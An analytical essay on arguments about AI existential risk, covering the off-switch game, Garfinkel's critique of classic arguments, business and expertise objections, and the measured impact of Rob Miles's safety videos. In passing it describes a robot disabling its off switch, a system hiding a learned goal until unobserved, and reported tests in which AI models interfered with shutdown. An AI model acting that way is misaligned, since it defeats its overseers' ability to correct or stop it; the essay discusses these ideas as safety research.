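They also analysed a more realistic human, who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from deferring is

*σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *C*

Here *S* is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as *U* rises, and *C* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices reflect what the action is worth. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, for example because of lightning.

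Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, even though the formula might suggest making robots as uncertain as possible. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants will choose badly, and the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their model the human's decision is the robot's *only* source of information about *U*. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

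*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the model as a game in which chance selects *U* and only the human sees the result. In this form, the model looks hard to apply to superintelligence. If AI comes to make better decisions than people, as Russell expects, a person judging a superintelligence's plan may be much like the toddler, and a well-meaning machine could conclude that it should not defer. The result is more persuasive when the machine is uncertain about what people value, because people have an advantage there even if they are worse at planning.

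The game does show that an off switch can work if the machine has the right kind of objective. Anyone relying on the switch must therefore first solve much of the problem of giving the machine such an objective, which the switch was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Do these arguments apply to trained systems?

The coffee robot has a fixed goal and pursues it with perfect consistency. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the classic arguments for AI risk had not shown that trained systems would be like that. He explained his doubts in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

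Garfinkel accepts the orthogonality thesis but objects to the picture in which engineers first build something superintelligent and then have to choose a goal for it before time runs out. In machine learning, he says, a system's goals and abilities develop together. Suppose engineers train a house-cleaning robot in simulation by rewarding it for removing dust. It will begin tearing open cushions and throwing away dusty valuables. The engineers will notice this long before the robot can take over the world, and nobody would buy it anyway, so they have to get the goal roughly right to have a useful product.

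He also criticises the step from "most possible goals would make a very capable system dangerous" to "we will probably build a dangerous system". Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, he argues, but it would be silly to predict that planes will fly with open windows. The prediction should depend on whether the design process tends to lead engineers towards safe versions. In written answers to Effective Altruism Forum readers, Garfinkel said that disaster would follow only if training methods that looked promising produced murderous systems and people failed to notice until they had built one. He was sceptical of both.

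This objection is better than any of the ten reasons because it deals with how people actually build AI. It also shows what the 2019 exchange left out. In *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, TurnTrout complained that none of the participants realised they should be debating how *probable* it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a system will learn to seek it. Russell had proved only that one robot in one invented problem would seek power.

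Garfinkel himself gave one of the best replies, which is that some jobs are much harder to judge than house-cleaning. An AI that plans cities might be good enough for people to use, even though its plans had faults that nobody could see for years. The engineers would then have got the goal right enough to sell the product but not to make it safe.

Another reply is that a system might learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it later. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented contraception. Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had recently developed a version of this argument under the name "mesa-optimization". In the most worrying case, the system understands that people would not use it if they knew its real goal, so it behaves well until it no longer has to. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he didn't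 properly understand why this should happen. If it did, it would undermine the most reassuring part of his argument, which relies on engineers noticing bad goals early.

*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* objects that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in Bostrom's book. That matters for judging Bostrom, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about trained systems. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* makes a criticism similar to Garfinkel's of fears about language models, and finds no good evidence that future ones will threaten humanity by themselves "even without being prompted towards a large-scale task". The qualification is important because many people want AI agents to do large tasks.

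Garfinkel never thought his criticisms justified ignoring AI safety. He still considered it a high priority and wanted people to work out the newer arguments in more detail.

The EA Crux Project's *Instrumental Convergence* reports that in tests in 2025 and 2026, some AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down, although ambiguous instructions may explain at least some of this behaviour. If the models interfered so that they could finish a task, the results support Russell's argument about the coffee robot. If it was unclear which instruction took priority, clearer instructions might fix the problem, much as LeCun would expect. Neither explanation assumes that anyone built a survival instinct into the models.

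## Does talking about the risk do harm, and did the video persuade anyone?

Two of the ten reasons are about the people who warn about the risk. One is that they don't understand AI, and the other is that they should keep quiet for the good of the industry.

### "You are just against AI because you don't understand it"

Writing about Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, Oren Etzioni compared people who fear AI to weavers attacking looms. He argued that when people don't know how a technology will affect them, they fill in the details with their fears. Russell replied that Hawking was familiar with scientific reasoning and that Musk had supervised and invested in many AI projects. He added that it would be even less plausible to call Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener or Marvin Minsky unqualified, all of whom had raised concerns.

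If the claim is that people worry because they don't understand AI, a few worried experts are enough to refute it. There are now many more than Russell listed. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to *Will AI kill everyone?*, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all think advanced AI could pose extreme risks.

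These names are much weaker evidence that the risk is real. LeCun won the same award and disagrees, and Turing and Wiener died long before anyone built a system like today's. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI* cites Philip Tetlock's forecasting research as evidence that experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field. A list of worried experts also leaves out everyone who isn't worried, so a survey is better evidence. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5%. He trusts such figures about as much as economists' long-term predictions, and says they aren't enough to decide policy by themselves.

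Miles made a similar point about evidence in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He imagined the world's most optimistic man saying, on a sunny day, that the weather is lovely. The man's bias would matter if his word were the only evidence, but anyone can look at the sky. Likewise, a person who can follow the argument about the coffee robot doesn't need Turing's authority to judge it.

Some people now question the motives, rather than the knowledge, of those who warn about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI into chains of reasoning, includes the claim that some people warn about AI because smarter AI threatens their status. Expertise doesn't rebut that accusation, since people who pride themselves on their intelligence may have the most status to lose. But AI researchers also have a motive to dismiss the warnings, because accepting them could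 mean admitting that their life's work is dangerous.

Russell also answered the charge of being "against AI", asking whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He argued that nobody would be building AI if it had no potential benefits, and that there will be no benefits if people fail to deal with the risks. The second claim is too strong, because AI is already useful even though nobody has solved the problem of controlling a superintelligence. But those benefits would end if AI caused human extinction.

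### "Talking about the risks of AGI is bad for business"

Russell replies that accidents hurt business more than warnings do. He gives the example of nuclear power, which had disasters at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Italy abandoned it in 1990, and several other European countries later announced plans to do the same. By his figures, the industry added about a tenth as much net capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before Chernobyl.

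The accidents probably explain only part of that fall. Reactors take years to build, so many that opened in the mid-1980s were ordered in the 1970s. American utilities had almost stopped ordering new ones before Three Mile Island, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

Someone worried about business could draw the opposite lesson from Fukushima. The radiation killed very few people, but the accident frightened German voters, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. If fear can damage an industry that much, AI companies have a reason not to spread it. Russell's answer is more convincing for warnings that lead engineers to fix something than for warnings that only alarm the public.

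Being frank about a danger can also help the industry but hurt the company that does it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company's frankness loses it $5 million in sales and saves the industry $20 million in expected accident costs. If ten companies share the saving equally, the frank one gets back $2 million and is $3 million worse off, although the industry gains $15 million overall. The objection can therefore be good advice for a single company even if Russell is right about the industry, which is an argument for requiring all companies to disclose risks.

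Steven Pinker thinks the warnings are unnecessary because the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will eliminate the serious risks. Russell answers that this culture didn't prevent Fukushima or global warming, and that where it does work, it consists of people pointing out what could fail and finding ways to prevent it. He also mentions Chernobyl, which is a less fair example because few people consider the late Soviet Union a model of safety. But the international experts who reviewed the Chernobyl accident brought the phrase "safety culture" into general use. Industries have often become safer by learning from their disasters, which won't work if nobody can recover from the first one.

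OpenAI's release of GPT-4, a language model, is a well-documented case of safety work taking time before a launch. The company finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI spent time in between evaluating the model, had outside experts try to make it misbehave, and reduced the problems they found. An early version answered some harmful requests that the released version refused.

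So safety work can slow a company down. The delay seems to have done little competitive harm here, as GPT-4 still outperformed rival language models on most standard tests when it came out. Pinker could fairly call this a safety culture at work, though it worked because people were looking for ways the model could fail, as Russell wants them to. The company also had a commercial reason to fix these problems. Businesses don't want to build products on a chatbot that explains how to hurt people, even if they have never thought about superintelligence.

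Many people suspect the reverse of the business objection, that companies talk about danger because it makes their products sound powerful. This is a good reason to be wary of vague and dramatic statements from people selling AI. It is a less plausible explanation for specific admissions, since saying that a model deceived its testers is bad advertising, or for delaying a model, which postpones sales. It also can't explain the warnings of Turing and Wiener, who had no AI to sell. Bengio has a similar suspicion about the other side, and says that many arguments for speeding up AI come from very rich individuals and corporate lobbyists who stand to profit.

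### Evidence that the video changed minds

At least one viewer says the video persuaded them. This viewer, who wrote the Effective Altruism Forum post that credited the list to Russell, had been hesitant about going into AI safety research. They wrote that the answers to the ten reasons convinced them to pay more attention to the subject and "potentially pursue AI safety as a career path". They were already considering the field, so the video may have removed some doubts rather than converted a sceptic.

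No video on Miles's channel had more than about 600,000 views by March 2024, so this video's audience was at most moderately large by YouTube's standards. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* recommends a different Miles video, a 2021 explanation of how a system can learn the wrong goal, as further reading for the week on goals and misalignment.

Miles worried that his videos didn't lead viewers to act. He told Clearer Thinking in 2021 that many viewers enjoyed them and would have liked to do more, but went on with their lives, perhaps with something interesting to say at dinner parties. He had just started a Discord server, an online chat community, where about a hundred of his financial supporters discussed AI safety and began projects together.

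The server also helped him answer viewers' questions under his videos, which he had no time to answer properly himself. A bot called Stampy copied the questions to Discord, where members discussed them and wrote replies. Other members voted for good replies by putting stamps on them, and the bot posted a reply on YouTube once it had enough stamps. A vote counted for more if the voter's own replies had earned many stamps. Each member's voting weight therefore depended on everyone else's, so Miles's software calculated the weights by solving a system of linear equations, with his own fixed at one. The project grew into AISafety.info, a website of questions and answers for everyone from sceptical newcomers to people looking for a way to help. Viewers can use it to learn more, though its existence doesn't show how many have.

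### What is a minute of Miles worth?

The most ambitious attempt to measure the value of AI safety videos is *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025). GiveWell is a charity evaluator known for publishing its calculations, and Abramovitch and Chen wanted something similar for AI safety. They began with the time people spend watching each channel, then adjusted it for quality:

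*quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Q*ₐ *× Q*f *× Q*m

Here *Q*ₐ is how valuable the audience is compared with people chosen at random worldwide, *Q*f is how well the videos convey an important message, and *Q*m is how closely that message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. Dividing the result by the cost gives a channel's cost-effectiveness. Abramovitch and Chen put good channels at roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar.

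They used the average Miles video as the standard for conveying a message, so he scored 1 on that factor by definition. They gave his audience a 12, partly because of an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked, varying the wording, and says they all mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos.

Those three are better evidence of persuasion than view counts, but the poll can't show how common such cases are. Abramovitch found most of the 50 at a regular social event and at Mox, a venue whose projects include AI safety outreach. He accepts that this biased the sample towards AI safety circles, where people who watched Miles and remained unconvinced would be much harder to find. Michaël Trazzi, who also makes AI safety videos, objected that people think of Miles first because he was the earliest AI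 safety YouTuber and shows his face.

The figures for Miles's viewing time and costs were rough. Abramovitch and Chen assumed that viewers watched a third of each video, which gave 31.6 million minutes. They found about $300,000 in grants over three years and extended that rate to ten years, for a cost of $1 million. Miles then corrected them in the comments. His channel's real total was 773,130 hours, or 46.4 million minutes, and the estimate had left out his appearances on Computerphile. Adding the appearances he made after he first had funding brought the total to about 121 million minutes. He also asked an AI research tool to add up his funding, and it found only about $300,000 altogether, less than he had thought.

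| Figures used | Viewer minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 |
| Miles's channel data, original cost | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 |
| With funded-era Computerphile videos, original cost | 121 million | $1 million | 121 |
| The same videos, Miles's funding figure | 121 million | $300,000 | 404 |

These are unadjusted minutes. Miles calculated that the original estimate had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, with the higher figure including his earliest Computerphile videos. His correction to the viewing time is hard to dispute, but his correction to the cost depends on what counts as a cost. According to a reply to his comment, the $1 million was probably meant to include the value of his unpaid work. But some of his grant money had paid for projects other than videos. Neither cost figure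 seems to include what Computerphile spent on its own videos.

These numbers describe Miles's work as a whole. If people watched a third of the ten-reasons video on average, or about five and a half minutes, even 600,000 views would total only 3.3 million minutes, about a fourteenth of his channel's total. The calculation doesn't show whether those minutes were more persuasive than the rest.

### What watch time cannot measure

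Martin Percy objected that YouTube gives creators no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their beliefs or did anything differently. He thought an honest title for the exercise would be a question about the cost per view of AI safety YouTubers.

Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, suggested counting what viewers do. A video by the channel Siliconversations urged people to email their political representatives about AI, and it led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A collaboration between the campaign group ControlAI and the channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, he believed, produced far fewer emails. Trazzi had a reason to want another measure, because his own channels had scored badly in the original estimate, but the comparison is still a good argument that views are a poor guide to action.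 Counting emails would be unfair to Miles, though, since a viewer may take years to change careers and watch many other things in the meantime.

Surveys can measure changes of mind more directly. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory said his organisation asks people whether AI is an existential risk before and after they see an article or video. On average, 22% changed their minds and still held the new view later. Nobody appears to have done this with the ten-reasons video. A simple experiment would be to show it to half of a group of sceptics, show the other half something unrelated, and question everyone again a few months later.

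Organisations are already using the watch-time figures to plan new projects. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* announces a paid three-month programme for twenty people and justifies it with an estimate of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. But this estimate is an average for existing channels, many of which have had years to find an audience, so beginners may do much worse. Abramovitch had warned that funders should care about what an additional dollar would achieve, which he had not measured.

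### Objections that are not among the ten

The viewer the video persuaded still worried that safety research might advance AI in general, or produce discoveries that careless or malicious people would misuse. Somebody replied that if everyone who cared about safety stayed away, other researchers would build AGI without them. Staying away could prevent AGI only if safety researchers were going to discover something essential that thousands of others, with billions of dollars, would never find. The viewer found this convincing.

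It is a good answer to the fear that safety research will make AGI possible, but a weaker one to the fear that the research will make AGI arrive sooner. Safety researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. This technique helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT, which attracted a lot of money to AI.

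*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, takes the worry much further by comparing AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. Equipment that lets her climb higher first will make the fall worse. Safety measures could similarly keep AI working until it is powerful enough for its failure to be catastrophic. Suppose an early failure would do 1 unit of harm and a late one 100. If AI is sure to fail early without safety work, then the work reduces expected harm only if it keeps the chance of the late failure below 1%. The argument therefore depends on failure being almost inevitable, which is what safety researchers are trying to change.

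Bengio's 2024 list includes several objections that are missing from the video's ten. Some people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophe, arguing that it distracts from the harm AI is already doing to human rights. He replies that nobody tells people to stop discussing climate change because it distracts from child labour, and that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms both want governments to regulate AI. This is partly true, but lawmakers have limited time, and a law about testing the most powerful models may do nothing for someone rejected by a biased hiring program.

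Another objection is that caution delays the benefits. Bengio would accept a later cure for cancer in return for a lower risk of losing everything. A rough calculation supports him if the delay makes AI safer. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of those alive. Even if AGI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth it for the people alive today. A delay in which nobody made any progress on safety would only lead to more deaths.

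Bengio also discusses the fear that China will overtake the West if the West slows down. This differs from the claim that nobody can control AI research, because a government might be able to restrain its own companies but think it foolish to do so alone. He answers that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster for both sides, which gives them a common interest in a treaty. But he admits that governments may take the familiar danger of a rival more seriously than the speculative danger of losing control of AI.

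Others hope that if everyone has access to AGI, the good systems will outnumber the bad. Bengio doubts that this would be enough, since an attacker could release a biological weapon while the defenders were still looking for a cure. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can recall every copy to fix a fault.

Some critics compare worrying about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite reward outweighs everything else. Bengio says a 5% risk isn't tiny. The comparison still applies to anyone who thinks the probability is one in a billion, and a survey alone wouldn't show that they are wrong.

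### Does answering bad objections make a case?

Refuting ten reasons for ignoring a danger doesn't show that the danger exists, especially if the reasons are easy to refute. Russell said he had heard dozens of arguments that hardly deserved an answer, such as that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. A senior AI safety researcher complained about a similar collection, *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, because its author had deliberately written some of the sceptics' reasons as straw men. The researcher said such posts mostly made them want to stay out of the discussion. A list of weak objections is unlikely to win over a thoughtful sceptic who doesn't recognise their own view in it if it can annoy even someone who works on AI safety.

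Bengio thinks that because so much is at stake, people need very strong evidence to conclude there is nothing to worry about. On that view, rebutting the reasons for complacency achieves a lot. But somebody first has to make the danger plausible, or the same rule would require people to investigate every imaginable catastrophe. One reader of Trötzmüller's interviews with sceptics commented that the most rigorous cases for AI risk, such as Bostrom's book and Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, aren't the ones people recommend most often.

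Newcomers also ask for an argument that the risk is real. In a forum thread that collected questions for AISafety.info, one person was struck by how little the people most worried about AI say about how it would destroy the world. Some replied that they were keeping the details to themselves to avoid giving anyone ideas. Others said a superintelligence would think of something people hadn't. A computational physicist rejected one popular scenario, in which AI builds microscopic robots, because inventing them would take a lot of experimentation. The physicist argued that anyone who wanted to convince people would have to describe a realistic way for AI to take over.
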